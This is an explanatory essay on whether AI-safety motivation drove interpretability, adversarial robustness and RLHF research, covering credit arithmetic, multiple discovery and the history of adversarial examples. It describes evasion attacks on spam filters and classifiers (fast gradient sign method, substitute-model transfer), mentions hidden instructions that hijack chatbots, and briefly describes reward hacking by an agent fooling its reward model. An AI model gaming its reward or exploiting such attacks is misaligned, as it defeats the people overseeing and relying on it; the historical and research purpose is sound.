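# Did AI safety motivation cause the growth of interpretability, robustness and preference learning?

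## What credit for a research field means, and how it can be tested

Interpretability, adversarial robustness and preference learning are areas of machine learning. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained model reaches its outputs. Robustness researchers try to build models that behave correctly even on inputs chosen to make them fail. Preference learning researchers use people's judgements about a system's behaviour to train it. People who feared a catastrophe from advanced AI took up all three early, and they still disagree, with outsiders and each other, about how much of the later growth they caused.

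In November 2023, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good and give money or careers to them. Pablo (2023) linked to his essay, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, on the movement's online forum, where a long argument followed. Alexander listed the movement's accomplishments, including malaria prevention and better conditions for hens. In AI, he listed "the foundations of AI interpretability" and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that he described as widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. He counted anything that the movement had either funded or done. He acknowledged that he had grouped effective altruists with the overlapping "rationalist" community and people worried about AI doom, because separating them would have been hard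 work.

Such a rule identifies who did a piece of work and who paid for it. It does not show what would have happened if they had done something else. One reader, titotal, replied that without effective altruism, many of the same people would still have given money and done good. The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Alexander hardly compared the size of the accomplishments and did not show that they were good on balance, since RLHF is controversial even among safety researchers. Lifland later noted that Alexander had admitted a mistake, which addressed part of his criticism. Another participant thought titotal's point was fairly weak for AI safety, because the movement's contribution there was so distinctive.

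The disagreement had changed little by 2026. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, credited Chris Olah with "more or less" founding mechanistic interpretability. A reader replied that AI companies would have done interpretability research anyway, because customers do not want a black box. The blogger henryaj wrote in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that two early effective altruists, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, co-invented RLHF, but conceded that the counterfactual "is unknown".

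### The three fields and the motive

A neural network consists of many layers of simple numerical units, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. An engineer can print out every one of those numbers and still not know why the model turned down a loan application. Researchers in explainable AI try to give users reasons for individual predictions like this. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) justifies such work by the growing use of opaque models for high-stakes decisions in healthcare and finance, a motive unrelated to catastrophe. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the network's computations, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

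Work on adversarial robustness starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An attacker can alter the pixels of a photograph too faintly for a person to notice and make an image classifier mistake one object for another. A spammer who misspells a telltale word is trying the same thing on a mail filter. Many people have ordinary reasons to care about this, such as protecting banks from fraud or making sure that car cameras work. Safety researchers also worry that if a model fails under pressure today, a much more powerful one may fail in the same way later.

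Learning from human preferences is a way of telling a system what to do. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a programmer normally writes the rule that produces the reward. Some goals, such as "give a helpful answer", are hard to write as a rule. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of behaviours and the agent learns from the comparisons. RLHF adds a reward model, which researchers train on people's comparisons of outputs to predict which output people will prefer. The system then trains against the reward model's scores, so a modest number of human judgements can guide a very large number of training steps.

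Safety motivation here means doing or funding research because of concern about catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Merely wanting a product to work does not count, and a person can have this concern without being part of effective altruism. Safety motivation can influence a field through people who choose the subject, money that pays for it, and arguments that persuade others to take it up. People working on the same project can also have different motives. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, says that he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI to get a basic technique running so that he and others could study its deeper failures. Some of his colleagues may have joined because the engineering interested them, and in that case they would have done their share of the work without the safety concern.

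### Existence, timing and direction

Whether safety motivation caused the field's growth can be divided into three questions, which may have different answers: whether the field would exist without that motivation, when it would have arrived if so, and what its questions, methods and aims would have been. A timing effect is how much earlier a result or field arrived because of someone's work. A direction effect is a change in what questions the field's researchers ask and how they try to answer them.

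People who seem to disagree about credit are sometimes answering different questions. Replying to critics beneath his post, Christiano said that someone would have done RLHF sooner or later, but that it was valuable to do it early and to steer people towards a cleaner method with an adjustable reward instead of cruder fixes. He is claiming an effect on the timing and direction of the work, not on whether it would exist. Evidence that others would eventually have developed RLHF therefore doesn't refute either claim. Showing that safety researchers did it first also doesn't establish that the field needed them.

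Direction is the hardest of the three to measure because it has no unit. Usually the most one can do is compare what safety-motivated researchers built with what another group built when it worked on the same problem without that motive.

### Arithmetic of credit

The common measure of an actor's contribution is counterfactual credit, which is the value of the world as it is minus its value without that actor. Sempere (2019) uses this kind of subtraction in *Shapley values* and then shows how it goes wrong when several actors share a result.

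If two founders, A and B, are each indispensable to a project worth 100, the project would be worth 0 if either were missing. Each founder's counterfactual credit is therefore 100 − 0 = 100, and their credits add up to 200. Each subtraction is correct, but adding the results counts the project twice. A community that adds up its members' counterfactual credit can therefore claim several times the value of what actually happened.

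If two laboratories would each have made the same discovery, worth 100, without the other, then removing either one loses nothing, and each has a credit of 100 − 100 = 0. The credits add up to 0, although the discovery is worth 100. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time.

The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, removes both oddities. Imagine the participants arriving one at a time, and write down how much each adds on arrival. Do this for every possible order of arrival and take the average:

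Shapley value of A = average, over all orders, of (value with A and everyone before A) − (value with only those before A)

A's average contribution is 50 in both cases. With the two founders, A adds 0 when arriving first, because B is still missing, and 100 when arriving second. With the two laboratories, A adds 100 when arriving first and 0 when arriving second.

| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Counterfactual credit, each | Shapley value, each |
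|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two indispensable founders | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Two laboratories, either sufficient | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Under the Shapley value, the shares always sum to the total, and equal contributors get equal shares. Choosing between Shapley and counterfactual credit affects what people decide to do as well as how much praise they get. Sempere imagines twenty people who can each be an indispensable part of one project worth 100, or each carry out a separate project worth 10. Anyone maximising counterfactual credit picks the joint project, since 100 beats 10, and the total is 100 instead of 200. Under the Shapley value, the joint project earns each person only 5, so they choose the separate projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay that builds on Sempere's, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where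 people cooperate.

The Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit for a result after the event, but a poor guide to what a particular contribution changed. Suppose a donor can give to a programme that saves three lives and that another donor will almost certainly fund anyway, or to one that saves a single life and has no other backer. A simple Shapley calculation splits the three lives between the two possible donors, 1.5 each, and so ranks the first programme above the second, even though giving to the first would save almost no additional lives. Since the question about safety motivation is what it changed, counterfactual credit is the right measure, with the Shapley value as a check against counting the same achievement twice.

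In the two-laboratory case, each laboratory has a credit of 0 because the other would have done the work anyway. But if both took up the problem out of concern about catastrophe, neither would have done the work without that concern, so the motive has a credit of 100. A substitute reduces the motive's credit only if it is independent of the motive. In the discussion under Christiano's post, a critic did not accept the RLHF work at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, as evidence that others would have done it anyway, because many of the people were the same. Whatever one concludes about RLHF, the critic was right to check for independence.

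Replacement is also seldom certain or immediate. If the second laboratory had only an 80% chance of success, the first has an expected credit of 20. If it would have succeeded for sure but later, the first has earned the value of the time between. The simplest formula for a speed-up is

credit = yearly benefit × years gained

If a field produces a benefit of 10 a year and starts three years early, the credit for the early start is 30, even if the field was certain to start eventually. This calculation assumes a constant benefit. Suppose instead that the benefit is 1 in the field's first year, 2 in its second, and so on. After ten years the early field has produced 55 in total, and the same field starting three years late has produced 28. The difference is 27, the benefit of years eight, nine and ten. The gain from starting early therefore keeps growing with the field, as long as the head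 start lasts. It often shrinks, because latecomers can copy published methods and use cheaper computers. A field that starts three years late may be only one year behind after a decade.

If the thing that arrives early does harm, the same multiplication gives a negative result. This is why people who think RLHF hurried ChatGPT into the world, and that this was harmful, treat it as a reason for blame rather than credit. One participant in that argument, who called replaceability "a huge correction term", suggested asking how many dollars of investment had moved how far forward in time. Specific questions like this are useful because it is easier to find evidence against "safety researchers brought this result forward by two years" than against "safety researchers founded the field".

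### Multiple discovery and the case for inevitability

Those who think the fields would have appeared anyway can draw on a century of research on multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions with more than one independent inventor. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, the sociologist Robert Merton found some 260 cases in 1961. The blog gives as familiar examples the telephones of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray and the integrated circuits of Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce. Merton (1963) noted that several people had also discovered the idea of multiple discovery independently, and listed historians, inventors, lawyers,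 engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among those who had remarked on it.

*Classics in Historiography of Science*, a web page on Merton's work, quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that the discoveries made only once, which he called singletons, are the ones that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many findings unknown at his death, and others later made the same findings independently. The historian John Hedley Brooke reports that Merton also argued that scientists race each other for priority because they know someone else is close behind. On this view, a singleton is a discovery that others would have made if the winner had not got there first. Kelly (2010), a book-length case for the inevitability of technology, adds that the psychologist Dean Simonton found from Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue that inventors looked interchangeable.

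Ione (2026) collects several objections from historians and other critics: some discoveries fit the pattern much better than others, the account barely addresses singletons, and it neglects the education, focus and passion that individuals bring to a problem. Brooke is also wary, writing that simultaneous discovery "might seem" to support a simple picture in which facts accumulate until the innovation follows. If Merton counts a discovery made twice as support for the hypothesis, and assumes that a discovery made once would otherwise have been made again, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis.

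A catalogue of multiples is also a biased sample, because it includes only things that somebody invented. Ridley gives the counter-example of the wheeled suitcase. Wheels and suitcases had both existed for a long time, but nobody seems to have thought of combining them until very late, and Bernard Sadow applied for a patent only in 1970.

Multiples, discoveries made independently by two or more people, can be common even when many discoveries come late. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery within a decade, and that on average one of them will. The number who succeed then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. Nobody succeeds in 37% of cases, exactly one person does in another 37%, and two or more do in 26%. About four in ten of the discoveries that people made would therefore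 be multiples, and a historian might well conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though more than a third of the discoveries within reach were still missing at the end of the decade.

Whether a discovery counts as a multiple also depends on how finely it is described. Kilby and Noyce both invented the integrated circuit, so at that level it is a multiple. But Kilby's first circuit joined its parts with fine wires, while Noyce's design had metal lines laid directly on the silicon and was far easier to mass-produce. At that level of detail there were two inventions, and it mattered which one the industry followed. Multiple discovery is therefore decent evidence that a discovery would have been made without any one of its discoverers, weaker evidence that it would have been made at the same time, and close to no evidence that the field would have taken the same direction.

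Merton (1963) argues in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. In AI, cheap computing and large neural networks gave everyone the tools, and safety motivation may have supplied part of the attention. It added little attention to problems that companies, armies or hospitals already had investigators working on. But if only people worried about safety were working on a problem, Merton's argument does not show that discoveries were inevitable during that time.

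### Citations, grants and recollections

Nobody can rerun the 2010s without safety motivation, so the case that it caused these fields to grow has to rest on historical evidence, mainly citations, funding records and the accounts of the people involved.

Garfield (2004) recalls that Merton's multiples were one of the things that led him to take up citation indexing, the systematic recording of which papers cite which. Citation data can show when a paper became visible, which communities noticed it, and whether a literature was already growing before safety researchers arrived. If a field's citation curve keeps the same slope after they arrive, a large timing effect is unlikely. Citations are much weaker evidence of dependence. Many are courtesy citations, where an author mentions a famous paper because readers and reviewers expect it but takes the method from somewhere else. People also pass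 on ideas through conversation, shared code and job changes without leaving any citation. Citation counts can also miss papers. In the discussion of Matthews's article, a reader used what he or she called a "dumb search" to compare AI companies by citations to their recent interpretability papers, and warned that Anthropic's count was affected because it does not post its papers on arXiv, the main preprint server. This is a significant omission because Anthropic is one of the centres of the field.

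Funding records give dates, amounts and often a stated purpose, which is the closest thing to a written statement of motive. The most important records for these fields come from Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety research that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The main weakness of funding records is that funders are drawn to growing fields, so grants and publications can rise together whichever caused the other. Comparing the dates of grants and publications helps to separate cause from effect, as do cases in which a grant came years before anyone else showed interest.

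The effect of even an early grant depends on how other funders react to it. In Sempere's example, a charity spends $1 million on malaria nets. If this draws in $400,000 from another donor that would otherwise have gone to something half as useful, the charity's counterfactual credit is 1,000,000 + 400,000 − 200,000, or $1.2 million worth of nets. If instead a government would have spent $500,000 on the nets without the charity, and now spends that sum on something half as useful, the credit is 1,000,000 − 500,000 + 250,000, or $750,000. A grant to a university laboratory can likewise encourage a public agency to add money or free the agency to spend elsewhere, and a database of one funder's grants does not show which happened.

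Researchers' own accounts are the only direct evidence of why they chose a problem and what they expected others to do. In an unusually specific account, Christiano says that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He had first written about the approach in 2015. If he is right, few others were ready to do this work then. But he wrote this in a 2023 post defending his work, and others may remember those conversations differently. A critic in the same thread recalled that people who now called RLHF inevitable had once argued that it would probably not happen without them, but added that he might be misremembering.

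Self-interest can bias an account in either direction. Someone who wants credit for a method has reason to think that nobody else would have produced it, while someone accused of speeding up a dangerous technology has reason to think that anybody would have. It is safer to trust an account most where it goes against the writer's interest, and to prefer what people wrote at the time, such as a dated post or a paper's introduction, over what they recalled later. Memoirs can still be useful. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, discusses James Watson's memoir, which describes the discovery of the structure of DNA as a race between the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and a rival at Caltech. Although Watson told the story to his own glory, the race he describes is good evidence that he brought the discovery forward by only a short time.

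## Adversarial examples: from spam filters to deep networks, 2004 to 2018

In 2013, two groups of researchers separately worked out how to fool a neural network with small, calculated changes to its input. One group wanted to know whether criminals could get malicious files past a detector, and the other wanted to understand what image-recognition networks learn. Adversarial robustness is therefore an unusually well-described case of multiple discovery.

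The fullest history comes from security researchers. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari in Italy trace the field back to 2004 and complain that a growing number of papers date it to 2014, when deep-learning researchers took it up. Biggio and Roli did much of the early work themselves, so they have an interest in the earlier date, but their chronology rests on published papers that anyone can check.

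### Spam filters and malware detectors

Many early spam filters were linear classifiers. Such a filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. Biggio (2025) gives an example in lecture slides also titled *Wild Patterns*. The word "start" has a weight of +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have +1 each. "Campus", which appears mostly in legitimate mail, has −4. A message containing the five positive words scores 6, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer writes "St4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter does not recognise, the score falls to 3. Adding "campus" brings it to −1, and the message gets through, though a human reader understands it as easily as before.

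Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters in 2004, and Lowd and Meek followed in 2005. They showed that a few well-chosen changes could fool a linear filter without making the message much harder to read. To keep the number of changes small, the attacker starts with the words that have the largest weights. Defenders soon tried to spread the weight more evenly over the vocabulary, so that a spammer would have to alter more words. Several such countermeasures existed before 2010.

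Spammers did not need academic papers to find ways around filters. According to Biggio and Roli, in 2005 they began putting their text inside attached pictures, where word filters could not detect it. Mail providers responded by storing signatures of known spam pictures and running text-recognition software on suspicious ones. The spammers then added random noise to their pictures, much like the distortion in CAPTCHAs. Mail providers had to deal with spam whatever their views on the long-term future of AI. Dalvi's group was at the University of Washington, and Christopher Meek worked for Microsoft, which ran one of the largest mail services in the world.

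A small research community formed around the problem. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on machine learning more generally, separating those that corrupt the training data from those that deceive a trained system. In 2007, researchers held a workshop on the subject at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and a yearly workshop on AI and security was held for the tenth time in 2017.

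By the early 2010s, some of these researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the attacker has no fixed list of weights to exploit. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their attack succeeded half the time against a linear version of the detector. Against a nonlinear version, the most aggressive attack they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They supposed that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

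Biggio and his colleagues read this and asked what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier in the first place. They did not need to invert anything. The gradient of the classifier's score tells an attacker how quickly the score changes as each feature changes, which amounts to a list of weights that is valid near the current input. An attacker can follow the gradient a short way, compute it again and take another step. Their 2013 paper, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, wrote this as an optimisation problem:

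minimise g(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ being a valid input

Here x is the malicious file as a list of numbers, δ is the change, g is the classifier's score for "malicious", and ε is the largest change the attacker can make. The second condition depends on the application. Deleting part of a malicious file may break it, so in the PDF experiments the attacker could only add keywords.

The group trained PDF malware detectors on 500 samples from a collection of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, then attacked them. They also attacked a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s in 784-pixel images, and a few modifications were enough to turn a 3 into a 7. The attack also worked when the attacker could not see inside the detector. The attacker trained a substitute on 100 samples and attacked that, and the same changes usually fooled the real detector. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used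 the method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

### The school bus and the ostrich

The second discovery depended on the success of deep learning. In 2012, a deep network won the main image-recognition contest by a record margin, and many computer vision researchers began using such networks without knowing much about what the networks had learned. Szegedy and colleagues were among those who tried to find out. According to Biggio and Roli, the group looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently, and expected that change to be large and meaningful, such as a new background or a differently shaped object. The changes they found were almost invisible. In a well-known example, a network classified one picture as a school bus with 94% confidence and a nearly identical picture as an ostrich with 97% confidence.

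*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first posted in December 2013, reported the result. The title fairly describes the motive. Its seven authors had found something strange about networks that otherwise generalised very well from training images to new ones, and they wanted to explain it. They worked mainly at Google, New York University and the University of Montreal, so a technology company and two universities paid for most of the work.

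A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, all at Google, argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Many people had assumed the cause was extreme nonlinearity. The three supported their argument with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little computation.

When a network trains, an algorithm computes a loss, a number that gets larger as the network's answers get worse, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The fast gradient sign method leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss:

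x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In this formula x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of that rate, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore gets brighter or darker by the same small amount, ε, whichever increases the loss.

Close to the original image, the loss is roughly linear, so it rises by about the sum of each pixel's change times its slope. If no pixel may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its slope. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. An attacker needs to compute the gradient only once.

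In a linear model, many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and sums the results, and the average size of the weights is 0.1. An attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.01. On average, each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the output, so together they raise it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. If an image originally scored −0.8 and the boundary between two labels is 0, its score rises to 0.2 and its label changes.

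If the directions were random, most of the contributions would cancel out. With weights all 0.1 in size, the typical shift would be about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03, which is about thirty times smaller. That is why a network can handle an ordinary grainy photograph but fail on a picture with much fainter noise calculated to mislead it. The problem is worse for larger images, because doubling the number of inputs at the same average weight doubles the attacker's shift, while the random shift grows by only about 40%.

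The spammer who writes "St4rt" exploits the same arithmetic, because both attackers push features in the direction that their weights indicate. But the spammer changes a few words completely, while the attacker with the photograph changes thousands of pixels very slightly, so a defence against the first may do nothing against the second. For example, spreading the weights evenly forces the spammer to alter more words. But if every weight in the linear example is 0.1, the weights are already perfectly even, and the attack still shifts the output by 1.0.

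Goodfellow and his co-authors also put adversarial examples back into the training data, which is the "harnessing" of their title. They were interested in this partly as a way of making networks more accurate on ordinary images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made resistance the main goal and defined it mathematically:

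minimise over θ: the sum over training examples of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, an attacker looks for the worst small change to each image, and in the outer part, a defender picks the parameters that give the lowest loss under those changes. Madry's group solved the inner problem approximately, by taking repeated gradient steps from a random starting point, and then trained the network on the results. Biggio credits them with the first successful use of such training to protect against many kinds of attack at once. They introduced the work by citing security-critical systems such as self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. By 2017, the deep-learning researchers were giving the same reasons that the security researchers had given for years.

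### How separate were the two discoveries?

Biggio and Roli call the 2013 results a "parallel discovery" that "started from different premises", and they refer to a talk in which Ian Goodfellow, an author on the deep-learning side, gave the same explanation. Biggio and Roli could have claimed more credit by hinting that the later paper borrowed from theirs, but they say that the deep-learning researchers made the discovery independently.

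The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) also describes recent papers on deep networks as seemingly written without knowledge of the earlier research, and cites other authors who had made the same observation. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who became the best-known breaker of proposed defences, puts the 2013 paper by Biggio's group first in his reading list for newcomers (Carlini 2018).

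The deep-learning researchers also repeated work that the security researchers had already done. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence called distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs and ends up with almost no gradient for an attacker to follow. A year later, a group that Papernot also led broke the defence by attacking a smoother substitute network and applying the same input changes to the defended one. The Cagliari group had used substitutes in the same way in 2013. Later authors also reinvented the step-by-step gradient attack. Studying the 2013 paper closely would probably have prevented some of this repetition, which is further evidence that deep-learning and security researchers were not reading each other's work.

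The two groups' work was not entirely independent, however. Both used gradients, which anyone who trains neural networks computes routinely, and both worked when computers had become cheap enough for the experiments. These shared conditions make the coincidence less surprising, and Ogburn and Thomas would have called them preconditions of the invention.

The groups' methods differed in detail. Biggio's group fixed a limit on the change and looked for the input that the classifier would most confidently get wrong, as an attacker who wants to be sure of success would. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would produce any error. Biggio and Roli think it is a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimally changed, and trace it to the original purpose of the deep-learning work, which was to study how unstable networks are.

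The field mostly followed the deep-learning version. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, report that the overwhelming majority of added perturbations are mathematically limited in size, which keeps them hard to see. A burglar trying to defeat a face-recognition lock has no particular reason to respect such a limit. If security researchers had stayed in the lead, the typical paper might have been about files, emails and fraud, with limits set by what a real attacker can do. The deep-learning work greatly changed the field's direction, but the people behind that change were curious about image networks.

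### When the field took off

The subject stayed small for about a decade. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in surveys of AI security. Both counts stay low until about 2015. From around 2016, attack papers consistently outnumber defence papers. The gap grows as the literature expands and is largest in 2021.

The best-known count of papers on adversarial examples is the list Carlini compiled from arXiv. In a 2019 talk, he put the total at over 1,000 and growing by more than one paper a day. He stopped updating the list in September 2025. A research group at Waseda University in Japan has continued it, and the group's *New pages* gives the final length of Carlini's list as 13,697 entries.

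| Period | Papers | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2017 | more than 150 | about 75 | Biggio and Roli |
| By 2019 | more than 1,000 in total | more than 365 at that time | Carlini |
| 2018 to mid-2021 | more than 3,000 | more than 800 | Akhtar and colleagues |
| Late 2019 to September 2025 | about 12,000 | roughly 2,000 | Carlini's list, from Waseda University |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,806 | about 2,900 | Waseda University |

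The averages are simple divisions, and the counts do not all cover the same kinds of papers. Biggio and Roli counted papers that followed the deep-learning discovery. The Waseda group uses a classifier trained on Carlini's list, and its recent entries include work on corrupted training data and on hidden instructions that hijack chatbots, which a stricter count would leave out. Even so, differences in definition cannot explain a jump from about 150 papers to more than 1,000 in roughly two years. Rapid growth began in 2016 or 2017 and was clear by 2018.

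Carlini's recollections fit these dates. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* (2020), he describes the field as "rather immature" before he, Anish Athalye and David Wagner examined the defences presented at a leading conference in 2018. Most of those defences stopped standard attacks by making the network's loss hard to optimise, but they did not make the network more robust, and slightly modified attacks succeeded.

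The number of papers therefore measures attention but is a poor measure of progress. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can break defences on their own, researchers searched 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years. They found just over 10,000 (about 1.6%) that might be about adversarial examples and 1,652 that might propose a defence. They also note that later analysis had shown more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

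### The part that safety concern could have played

The field's two origins are strong evidence that it would have existed without anyone worrying about catastrophe. Spam, fraud and malware motivated one group, and curiosity about image networks motivated the other.

Without either group, the field would probably not have arrived much later. Two groups reached the result in one year. If that reflects a rate of about two a year, the expected wait for a third would have been six months. Two events give only a rough estimate of a rate, and the real wait could easily have been two years. But the security researchers already had an attack that worked on any classifier with a gradient, and deep image networks were the most talked-about classifiers, so somebody would have tried it on them.

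Spam research alone would probably not have led to 13,697 papers. The security researchers had a decade's start, but their field grew slowly until deep-learning researchers joined it, and as late as 2013 some of its members thought that nonlinear classifiers might be safe. This suggests that the growth came from deep learning and the companies putting it into products, rather than from AI safety. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the interest in the subject to the spread of image recognition into car autopilots, cash machines and phones that unlock when they recognise a face.

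The argument that safety motivation contributed rests on the people involved. Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, two of the seven people who wrote the 2013 paper, helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, with the stated purpose of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Goodfellow joined in 2016. In February 2017 OpenAI published an introduction to adversarial examples for a general technical audience, which the online reading list *awesome adversarial machine learning* credits to Goodfellow, Papernot and four others. The computer science blog post *When DNNs Go Wrong* (2017) recommended the introduction within the month as "excellent". The number of papers began to climb during the same period.

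However, the dates are evidence against a large effect. OpenAI did not exist when Szegedy's group found the phenomenon or when Goodfellow's group published the fast gradient sign method, and a later job at a laboratory is not evidence of an earlier motive. Goodfellow had worked on the subject at Google before he moved, and he returned there in 2017. Without OpenAI, he would most likely have spent that year on similar research elsewhere. Madry's group, whose training method became the standard defence, was at a university and gave security as its reason for the work. Safety funders' grants to robustness laboratories could have affected how quickly the field grew after 2016, but they came too late to have helped start it.

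Any head start may also have been worth little, since researchers describe the field's benefits so far as disappointing. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls even robustness to small, bounded changes "largely unsolved", and Biggio describes more than twenty years of work as "still small progress". Even if safety researchers did bring some of the 2017 papers forward by a year, many of those papers proposed defences that Carlini and others soon broke.

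## Robustness research funded and framed as AI safety, 2016 to 2026

In June 2016, when papers on adversarial examples were just beginning to multiply, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could start work on immediately. The paper illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or shut its eyes so that it sees no mess. Its owners might have time to check its work only occasionally. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or bring habits from a factory floor, such as using harsh chemicals, into an office where they do damage.

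"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" names only one of its five problems, distributional shift, as a robustness problem. A model learns from data with one distribution, p₀, and then has to work on data with another, p*. The goal is for the model to perform well on p* most of the time and to recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The paper gives the example of speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which did badly on noisy ones and were often very confident in their mistakes.

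A standard remedy is to count each training example x more or less heavily, with the weight

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x)

If 10% of the training recordings are noisy but half of the recordings in real use will be, each noisy one counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each clean one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. If only one training recording in 1,000 is noisy, each noisy one counts 500 times, and the result depends on a handful of recordings. Ordinary data contain almost nothing that resembles an adversarial example, so the method has almost nothing to count more heavily and gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the worst possible input.

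*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mentions adversarial examples only briefly, in its discussion of reward hacking. If a neural network decides how much reward an agent gets, the agent might find inputs that fool the network. The paper recommends "existing research", including the adversarial training that Goodfellow's group had already published, but warns that this would solve only part of the problem. It lists security, including what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system, among the related topics that other people were studying. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the paper's list of problems a "commonly cited taxonomy", so many researchers must have known of it. The paper could have given someone working on adversarial examples a reason to care about the subject, but it didn't provide a method.

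Much of the public discussion of AI risk was about superintelligent machines pursuing the wrong goals, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully. Its examples included confident but wrong medical diagnoses and an agent that overloads a power grid, and it argued that such problems would matter more as systems became more autonomous. This makes the influence of safety arguments harder to trace. A researcher whom the paper convinced could work on these problems for years without ever mentioning catastrophe, so a later paper's stated motive is weak evidence on its own, and the people and dates behind it are better evidence.

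### Tiny changes and real attackers

In July 2018, four researchers at Google and one at Princeton examined which attacks the new defences were meant to stop. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty recent papers assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They searched for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible, and could not find a convincing one.

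Real attackers usually have much more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to get past a copyright detector, and viewers won't mind. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and his co-authors sorted attackers by what they must preserve: the exact appearance of an image, its content, an innocent look, a working payload such as a virus, or nothing.

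They then tested the defence by Madry's group, then the best known for handwritten digits. When they altered only the background pixels and left the digit readable, the defended network got every image wrong. They also drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle, without using knowledge of the network, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

A defence can even make a system easier to attack. Many defended networks make more mistakes on ordinary images, and an attacker can simply submit ordinary images until one gets through. Suppose a defence costs L percentage points of accuracy on normal inputs and gains G points on attacked ones. If a fraction q of all inputs comes from attackers, the defence is worth having only when

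q × G > (1 − q) × L, which means q > L / (L + G)

If a defence lowers accuracy by 5 points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 45 points on attacked inputs, it improves overall accuracy only when attackers supply more than 10% of the inputs. For one published defence, the break-even point was 7.1%, assuming attackers stayed within the limits set in academic research.

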